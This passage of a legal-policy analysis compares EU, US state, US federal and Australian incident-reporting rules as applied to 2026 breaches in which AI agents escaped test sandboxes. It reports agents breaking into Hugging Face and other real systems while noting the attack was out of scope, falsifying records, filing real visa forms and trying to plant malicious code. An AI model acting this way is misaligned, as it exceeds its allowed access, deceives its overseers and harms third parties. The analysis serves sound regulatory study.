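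The model's similarity in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol does not establish a shared origin. The Commission should be able to find out whether they share one, because it can ask OpenAI for the training history. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a court might also reject their broad idea of a "model".

The exemption might also end when a model escapes its testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the central question as whether the Act covers rogue models that do this. One argument for coverage is that the exclusions protect research activity, and an agent breaking into another company's servers is no longer doing research, so the reason for exempting it no longer applies if it affects the EU market.

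This argument is attractive as policy, but the Act's text only partly supports it. An escape does not place the model on the market, because the developer does not supply it to anyone. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, since it was written for deliberate trials of a system, not a hacking test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox. A better argument is that Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and attacking Hugging Face was not part of the activity that OpenAI had set up. OpenAI would answer that the attack resulted from the test and cannot be separated from it.

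### What the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol changes

Most of these difficulties do not arise for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available in July. If it was available in the EU, as seems likely, it was on the Union market and neither exclusion still applied.

Sol was still the same model when OpenAI ran it with its classifiers off. Under the Code of Practice, one model may have many versions, with different tools or safety measures. When companies assess systemic risk, "model" includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. The Code also defines "use" of a model to include use by the signatory itself, so a hacking test inside OpenAI is a use of Sol.

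The remaining question is whether Sol's involvement in the attack was enough to meet the Code's test. Outside investigators estimated that about 95% of the roughly 700 agents ran on the internal-only model, which leaves around 35 running on Sol. The Code requires only that a model's involvement led to a serious breach, directly or indirectly, even if the model did not play the largest part.

Sol itself carried out a break-in and exposed private data. If those acts were serious, on their own or as part of the wider attack, OpenAI had a duty to report them whatever the status of the other model. That duty would apply even though the breach as a whole would probably have happened without Sol, as OpenAI could argue.

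That report could not sensibly have left out the internal-only model, because under the Code a report should include the chain of events that led to the incident, and the Sol agents were using methods that the other agents had found. The AI Office can therefore learn about the unreleased model through reporting on the released one, without first settling whether Article 55 covers the unreleased model.

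Applying the Act on this basis depends on luck. If OpenAI had run the internal-only model alone in July, the harm to Hugging Face would have been almost the same, but the duty to report it would have been much less certain. A developer could even reduce its legal exposure by testing only unreleased models, and a safety law should not encourage that.

### The other breaches under the Act

Anthropic's three July disclosures raise a question about when the EU AI Act applies. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems during pre-release tests, when Article 2(8) arguably exempted Anthropic. Both were production models by the time Anthropic found the breaches in late July.

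The Act does not state clearly whether a provider must report an old incident once the model involved has gone on sale. In favour of a duty, the Code's deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the guidelines treat the tested snapshot and the product as the same model. The AI Office also supervises the product and would want to know what it did during testing. But an exemption for testing would mean little if the duty returned on the day of release. I think a duty to report is the better reading for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The internal research model in Anthropic's third incident, however, raises the same dispute as OpenAI's.

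Anthropic's breaches also have to meet the definition of a serious incident. Opus 4.7 took email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account, which may have led to an infringement of data protection law if EU law applied to that company's users. The victims' names and locations are not public. Google's model got into three companies' systems, but Google says it stopped each time and retrieved no information, so the case for a serious incident is weaker.

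The breach of the Medicare statistics portal is probably outside the Act because an internal-only model caused it, the known harm was small, and the affected system belonged to Australia.

OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki, but The Next Web points out that nobody has explained which obligation it was filed under. Nobody stole anything, and no measurable harm has come to light, so none of the deadlines in the Code obviously applies. It is also unknown whether the agents ran on a released model.

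OpenAI may have filed the report out of caution, to build goodwill or because it thought it had to, so the filing does not settle what the law requires. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has also published a template for such reports. Encouraging companies to report doubtful cases is sensible, because the AI Office can only assess incidents it knows about and can ignore reports it doesn't need.

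If the five-day deadline applied to the wiki, OpenAI probably missed it, because its officials had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before it became public.

### What the Commission has done

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an online article of uncertain origin, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the main breaches before they became public. The official did not rule out more formal follow-up. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and Bastians and Herbosch also report that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, so the evidence is stronger for OpenAI's notice than for Anthropic's.

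If the official was right, OpenAI was well within the five-day deadline. It linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July, and it announced the link on 21 July. Anthropic had found its three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July, the day before it published. It could have informed the Commission before publication and still have been a day late. An informal message also may not count as a full first report with the information the Code requires.

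The Commission evidently wanted more information than the companies had volunteered. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission had contacted both companies in October to ask about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission sent each company two requests and received replies on 24 November. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

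In October, Euronews and Constantin both described the Commission as investigating the companies, which may be fair in the everyday sense. But in December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A request for information gathers facts and does not imply that the Commission has found a violation.

According to people familiar with the matter, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, but might wait until January 2027. As of 4 December, it had not announced any. If it opened proceedings, it would still have to establish an infringement before it could impose a fine.

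The people who spoke to Bloomberg also said that, despite the Act's exemptions for research, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The dispute would then be about the duty to assess and reduce risks, which expressly covers development, rather than the duty to report incidents.

Poor risk management looks like the Commission's better case. Both companies had apparently told it about the breaches, so a complaint about late or missing reports would be difficult to prove. The Commission could much more easily fault OpenAI for letting the June test continue and Anthropic for failing to check that its test environments were offline. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to the models involved. Under its guidelines, this duty runs continuously from the start of pre-training, at least for models that later reach the market.

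A formal case might also establish facts that the voluntary investigations could not. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident. Under the Code, the company does the root-cause analysis itself. But the Commission can demand documents and can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

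Outsiders have limited ways to start such a case. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on another provider's model have their own complaints channel, which Hugging Face could use only if it were such a customer. Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblowing tool. Staff at a testing company such as Irregular could therefore report a breach they saw, even if the developer did not know about it or preferred to keep it quiet.

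Politics could affect how far the Commission pursues the cases. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the cases to increase tensions with the United States. If the Commission fines either company, that company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which could then decide whether the Act covers a model its developer never released.

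## New York, Illinois, US federal law and Australia

New York and Illinois have both passed frontier AI laws modelled on California's SB 53. They give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The two laws were not in force during the 2026 breaches and would have made little difference if they had been, because both copy California's narrow definition of an incident. US federal law has no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, though a bill in Congress would create one that fits the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches much better than the state laws do.

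### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model by California's computing threshold and a large developer by California's revenue threshold. It also lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, in almost the same words, including the clause on models that deceive their developer.

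Developers must report an incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has, so they cannot wait until they are certain. On 10 August, OpenAI's representative told California legislators that he could not yet give the Hugging Face breach a legal classification. In New York, the deadline may already have passed while a company still cannot classify a breach.

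Knowing about the hack would not by itself have started the reporting period. The deception clause is the only one the hack might meet, so OpenAI would also have needed to know that its agents had been falsifying records, and it is unclear when it learned this. If the discoveries of 20 July had been enough, the report would have been due on 23 July instead of 4 August.

The RAISE Act could exclude some internal use, because it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. While a product with customers there easily qualifies, the Act might not cover a research prototype that runs on computers elsewhere for staff elsewhere. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype.

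New York is stricter than California on some smaller points. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and pay a share of the office's costs.

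The difference from California most likely to affect future breaches is the New York office's power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including information after a critical safety incident. It could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of break-ins that hurt nobody without needing a new law, whereas in California any change to the definition has to go through the legislature. A developer would probably object that New York's legislature had already decided which incidents to cover, and a court might agree.

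### Illinois' SB 315 and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' law on 6 July 2026, the day before OpenAI restarted the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Springfield Business Journal reports that he blamed politicians' ties to the industry for Congress's failure to pass a similar law. The bill had passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

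The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds and the same four kinds of incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an emerging common model for state laws. A developer must send its incident report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue if the developer fails to report. In California, the attorney general may learn of an incident only if Cal OES passes the report on.

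Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than California does. Both states' laws give specific rights to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but according to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Other employees who report violations are therefore protected too. This might have helped an OpenAI engineer who had no formal safety role but was worried about the June decision to continue testing, although only if the decision violated the act.

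The duties in the two states start at different times.

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | From 1 January 2028, every year |
| State's first report on incidents | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

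Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read those versions on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

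An audit could reveal some of the failures behind the 2026 breaches. The safety framework has to describe how the company manages risk from internal use and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor checks whether the company follows it. If a company committed in its framework to verifying that hacking tests were offline, an auditor could ask for the records of those checks. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had made such a check before July, so an auditor would have found no records.

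However, the audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. On a literal reading, the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The drafters may have intended otherwise, since another provision lets developers follow an equivalent federal regime instead only if that regime includes audits of incident reporting. An annual audit would also have come too late for the OpenAI test, in which the break-in happened within a week of the restart.

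Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three states' shared definition. That seems right, though the Hugging Face breach comes closer to meeting it than the others.

Developers might have to report a 2026 breach under these laws if they discover it after 1 January 2027. OpenAI could find an old incident that late, because it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns the facts, which suggests that it would have to report such an incident. A company could argue that the duty did not exist when the incident happened, and neither act resolves this question.

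### What federal law already requires

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Congress has instead passed laws against particular harms, such as misleading investors or exposing patients' data. If a model breaks into a server without causing one of those harms, these laws may not apply. Most of them also place the duty to report on the company that suffers a breach, not on the developer whose model carried it out.

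The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule did not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face in July because all three were privately held. Anthropic has since filed for a public share offering, and the rule would cover it once it is listed.

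The rule already covers Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. But it requires a company to disclose an incident's likely effect on its own finances and operations. A model's break-in at a little-known business would hardly affect companies of that size, so it might not be material to their shareholders even if it seriously harmed the victim. The rule might apply if the developer risked a large lawsuit or the loss of major customers because of the break-in.

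All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require notice to regulators. The details vary by state, and federal notification laws cover only particular industries, such as healthcare and finance. These laws protect the people whose data is exposed, so the duty normally falls on the organisation that holds the data.

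With Claude Opus 4.7, that organisation was the company whose users' email addresses and chat histories the model collected. Whether it had to notify anyone depends on where its users live and what the model took. It could not have notified them before it knew about the breach, and the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. A victim's legal duty to its users can therefore depend on a warning from the developer, which no general federal rule requires.

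The developer has its own notification duties if an agent exposes personal data that the developer holds. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read in the company's systems in July probably did not trigger those duties, because passwords and keys for machines are not usually personal information.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Merken and Scarcella, these could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. A developer might be more exposed to such a case if it publicly describes its tests as isolated than if it says nothing about an incident. The FTC's powers are therefore most useful for punishing false reassurance, and they set no reporting deadline.

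On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026). If so, the breach did not prompt the inquiry, though it may well have become part of it.

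### Hacking law when nobody ordered the hack

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Fischer and Presta explain that it requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. They argue that when an AI system acts by itself, no responsible party can be clearly identified, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility.

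The Hugging Face case shows the difficulty. The agents wrote that they knew the attack was out of scope, but prosecutors cannot charge a model. OpenAI's staff, whom prosecutors could in principle charge, intended the agents to attack practice software inside a sandbox. Nothing published suggests that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

Merken and Scarcella are less pessimistic about enforcement. They say the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and cyber laws by arguing that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. The best evidence for that argument would be OpenAI's decision in June to let the test continue after its responders had seen agents getting into the company's network.

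That evidence could support a claim of recklessness, since OpenAI knew its containment had failed. It is weaker evidence that the company intended to access someone else's computer, which the hacking law requires. The case for intent would be stronger against a developer that knew its agents were inside a third party's systems and left them running. According to the published timeline, OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion until a week after the attack had ended.

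The problem of intent disappears if a person directs the model. An employee who uses an unreleased model to break into another company has the required intent. The law therefore covers malicious insiders much better than it covers the unsupervised agents behind the 2026 breaches.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only punishes unauthorized access, so even a successful prosecution would not create a duty to report. The Act may also discourage disclosure, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason to say as little as possible.

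### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The most relevant federal bill is H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, two days before OpenAI's responders found agents in the company's network. According to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, the government has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

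Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models to cover. The choice would depend on what a model can do, especially whether it is capable of the behaviour the bill is about, so an internal-only model could qualify. A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of the following has occurred:

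- a model tries to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
- someone steals model weights, or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy them out
- a model shows dangerous abilities in cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction or, unprompted, the automation of AI research
- one of these events was likely and would have posed a serious risk, but luck or a third party's action prevented it

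None of these items requires anyone to have been hurt. Unlike the state laws, the last item would make some near misses reportable. It might have covered Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during the UK AI Security Institute's test, because an alert maintainer stopped it. But the institute was running that test, so Anthropic's deadline would have started only when the company learned of the attempt.

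The bill's exception for evaluations is narrower than SB 53's. It would exempt behaviour only if a test designed to elicit that behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production.

OpenAI could hardly have used the exception for the Hugging Face breach, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on practice software, not on OpenAI's package server or another company. The bill would also have applied before the breach, since OpenAI's responders saw the network intrusion on 27 June. A report would have been due by 4 July, three days before the company restarted the test. The report alone would not have stopped the attack, but it would have given the Commerce Department a chance to ask why the test was continuing.

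The Medicare breach also fits the bill's wording, because the model gained unauthorised access to a server while answering a research question. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and would have had to report it to the Commerce Department by 19 August. The bill does not require a developer to inform the victim, so Australia would have heard sooner only if the department had passed the information on.

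The result is less certain for the breaches in Irregular's test environment. The models were instructed to break into a company and broke into the wrong one. A developer could argue that the test elicited this behaviour and that the models customers use would not act this way. Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning and recklessness would make the exception harder to claim, because those tendencies could appear in other work.

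In return, the bill would exempt reports from public disclosure and bar regulators and private litigants from using them against the developer in most proceedings. The government could still use a report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could still sue using evidence obtained elsewhere. These protections should make companies more candid, but a victim such as Hugging Face could not rely on the developer's report to prove its case. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

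The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Moran introduced it, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined as cosponsors in late August, when PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed the bill as introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

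### Other bills and a new Congress

Several other bills would require some form of incident report. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's July announcement. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous model, and would require developers to have the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would address the kind of delay OpenAI had when it took nine days to find every running copy of the model family that its internal-only model belonged to.

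S. 5601, a Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply only to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that these suppliers would have 72 hours to disclose an incident that poses an acute national security risk. The bill mainly addresses espionage, theft and sabotage aimed at the models, so it would fit the theft of model weights better than a break-in by a model into someone else's servers.

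House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a bill that people familiar with it considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Mark Warner and two other Democrats later introduced their own bill on AI risk management and security (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*).

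Senators have also questioned AI companies about these incidents. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Blunt Rochester had already written to Meta about a break-in by its own model. Such inquiries can uncover facts after an incident becomes public, but they don't help with incidents that senators haven't heard of.

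In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect much more oversight of technology companies after Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. They add that incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would reduce their authority. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds bipartisan support for compulsory rules on the most advanced models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House, so states may act first.

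### The White House accord and a reporting process

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta say it commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might uncover an incident that a company had kept quiet, but neither account mentions a promise by the companies to report incidents to the government or the victim.

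The White House asked for more in October, after Anthropic disclosed a case involving the State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that a model under test was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

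No existing or proposed law discussed here would clearly have required that report. The form was open to the public, so using it was unauthorised but not a breach, and the model is not known to have deceived anyone at Anthropic. Even so, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

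This demand is broader than any of the state laws, since it has no injury requirement and allows no delay. No published account identifies a statute behind it or a penalty for ignoring it. The next day, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, which are also voluntary. Large developers may comply anyway, because the government is an important customer and can make trouble for them in other ways. A company with an embarrassing incident and little federal business would have less reason to comply.

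The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### Australia's planned duty to report hacks

Australia has responded more directly to the Medicare breach. Stanciuc reported that the government plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. A duty triggered by the hack itself, rather than by death or enormous losses, would cover that breach even though the known harm was small.

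The scope of a reporting duty will depend on what counts as a hack. A duty limited to successful break-ins would cover the Medicare portal incident but not the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare. There would be argument over whether it covered the incident in Victoria, where OpenAI's agents used an exposed key. Including attempts would give the regulator earlier warnings, but also many reports of harmless activity.

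Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email. If the notice had gone to a regulator with a staffed reporting line instead of a public inbox, someone would probably have read it sooner, and the regulator could have told both the agency and the government. The regulator would also need authority over foreign companies, because the developers whose models have caused these breaches are American and may run their tests entirely abroad.

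Parliament has so far mainly put facts on the record. Its inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI's Jason Kwon in October, and the emails and messages that a minister tabled in November showed how the government had handled the warning. The separate government inquiry has the harder task of deciding whether OpenAI committed an offence. If the relevant Australian offence also requires intent, investigators will face the same problem as American prosecutors, because nobody told the model to break in.

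## How the reporting rules compare and how they could change

The table lists the dates that companies, governments and reporters have published for each breach. All dates are in 2026, and "unknown" means no published account gives the date.

| Breach | Model's status | Event | Developer knew | Victim heard | Regulator heard | Public heard | Did California require a report? | Did the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
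| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Mostly an internal-only model, with a public one in a smaller part | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | EU, by 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Disputed | Disputed |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | Internal-only | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | From OpenAI, unknown; from the victim, 15 September | 24 September | No | No |
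| OpenAI, website sharing a fictional target's name | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | No | Disputed |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Two production models in pre-release tests, one internal-only | From April, days unknown | By 24 July | From 27 July | EU, before 30 July | 30 July | No | Disputed |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Early snapshot of a later production model | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | No | Disputed |
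| Meta | Released in July; status during the test unknown | Unknown | Late July, by Irregular's account | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | No | Disputed |
| Google | Unknown | May, days unknown | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September | No | Disputed |

The last two columns contain no clear "yes". The "no" entries are judgements about the most likely reading, since no court has ruled on any of these cases. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) similarly concluded that the state laws arguably did not apply to the Hugging Face breach in July. They were unsure partly because nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports settled that question, so the case for a report is now stronger than when they wrote. But the condition they thought hardest to meet, a materially increased catastrophic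 risk, is as uncertain as it was.

The EU dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a Commission official's remarks of 31 July, quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In four of the seven rows, nobody has published when the victim heard of the incident. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the German wiki, but its spokesman did not say when the report arrived, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

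### How long the reports took

Three cases have dates precise enough to compare with the legal reporting deadlines. Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California allows 15 days.

| | Event to discovery | Discovery to first notice to the victim | 72 hours after discovery | 5 days after | 15 days after |
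|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 55 days | 29 days | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August |
| Anthropic's April breach | 85 to 114 days | 3 days at the earliest | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August |

These deadlines are for notifying a regulator, so the date a victim was told is only a rough measure of compliance. By that measure, OpenAI easily met every deadline in the Hugging Face case, and Anthropic sent its first notices just as the 72-hour limit expired. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal came 14 days after the longest deadline.

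The results change if the clock starts with the intrusion. OpenAI would have had until 14 July under a 72-hour rule and 16 July under a five-day rule, and on both dates it still did not know that its agents were in Hugging Face's systems. Only California's 15-day deadline, which would have fallen on 26 July, would have given it enough time to discover the intrusion and report it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* also counts from the intrusion. That is how the delay looked to Hugging Face, but for most of that time OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion.

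The same is true of the other two cases. Even in the Medicare portal case, about two thirds of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. A shorter reporting deadline would have helped Australia but made almost no difference to Hugging Face or to Anthropic's victims.

### Harm, tests and the start of the clock

A law can require a report when harm occurs or when it could have occurred. The state laws mostly require actual harm. *AI Act incident notification* points out that the EU Act also uses the word "incident" to define a serious incident, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "event". Other EU digital laws often use "event" for a situation that might lead to an incident. An agent's escape from its sandbox would be an event in that sense, even if the agent touched nothing outside.

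Arnold and Llerena object that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government learns little it would not have heard anyway. They would instead require companies to report information likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. This could include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted.

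This describes the purpose of reports well but would be difficult to apply as a legal test, because whether behaviour is "unexpected" depends on what the company had already seen. OpenAI could have argued that July's message board was expected, since its staff had found one in May. A rule based on an observable fact, such as entry into someone else's system, would make that argument harder to use. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency refine the list, because some kinds of event will become less worth reporting once people understand them.

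Testing needs some exemption, because a hacking test that produces successful hacks is working as intended, but it is difficult to decide where the exemption should end. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts had been debating whether to change the EU's exemption. A Commission official has since said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

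Courts may not accept this reading of the present text, but it would make a sensible amendment. A developer could still observe any behaviour it likes inside the sandbox. The EU already requires incident reports from some tests of AI systems, under Article 60(7) of the Act, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act, US NIST Target Cyberattacks on AI Systems* (2024) notes, so reporting from tests has a precedent.

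When the reporting period starts matters most if an investigation is slow. If it starts at confirmation, a company controls its own deadline, because the company decides when it has investigated enough. Starting at reasonable suspicion avoids this but leads to some mistaken reports. The choice between the two would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went from an unexplained alert to a public announcement in two days. In the Medicare portal case, the difference could have been as much as a month.

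Counting the reporting deadline from the event would pressure companies to detect breaches, but it would also punish a company for missing a deadline it could not have known about. It would be better to count from when the company first suspects a breach and impose a separate duty to monitor. Reports should also give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that a regulator could see whether a company takes a day or three months to notice its agents' break-ins.

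Arnold and Llerena would allow more time to report many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can focus on containment. If an early report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller report. That works for the regulator but not for the victim, who can be told in one message and may still have an intruder in the system or stolen keys in circulation.

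### Who decides, and who reads the report

Under all the laws discussed here, the developer is the first to decide whether an event must be reported. Arnold and Llerena consider the state laws circular because a company must establish deception and increased catastrophic risk before it reports, even though reporting is meant to produce the evidence for those judgements. Regulators may also never learn of the events a company decides not to report.

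With a simple trigger, the company would report the facts and the regulator, rather than the company, would decide how serious they were. Something similar happened with the German wiki, when OpenAI filed a report even though no one could say which obligation required it.

The content of a report matters as much as the trigger. Arnold and Llerena complain that existing state laws ask for little more than a date and a short summary. They list what officials would need to know about an event like the Hugging Face breach:

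- how hard the sandbox was to escape, and what instructions and pressures the agents had
- how the model's safeguards differed from those of the public version
- how long detection and containment took, and whether similar incidents had come first
- whether any harm is continuing, and when and how the company plans to restart the model

By the end of August, OpenAI had voluntarily published answers to most of these questions about Hugging Face. The question about earlier incidents turned out to be the most important. A report filed in July with only a date and a summary would probably have omitted the message board in May and the decision to let the June test continue.

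Regulators also need a way to request more information. The Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It sent its first formal requests to AI companies on 29 August, less than a month after it gained these powers. California's emergency services office has no comparable power under SB 53.

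A report is of little use if it stays with an agency that cannot act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit how companies' internal-use assessments can be shared, because the federal government is better placed to handle national security threats. They also point to Article 78(5) of the EU Act, which allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. With such an agreement, Australian officials might have learned of an incident at an American developer through a monitored channel.

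Some information should be shared even more widely. Other companies use the JFrog software in which OpenAI's agents found flaws. They needed the fix but not the details of the breach, and a regulator can warn companies about such flaws without naming the AI developer or describing the attack.

### Near misses and their costs

The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument for near-miss reporting. OpenAI's warning signs in May and June are not known to have harmed anyone outside the company. An outside official who had heard about all of them might have seen the pattern that OpenAI's staff missed, since different people there saw different parts of it. But the official would have had only ten days between the June alert and the restart of the test, and a small, busy office could easily have taken longer.

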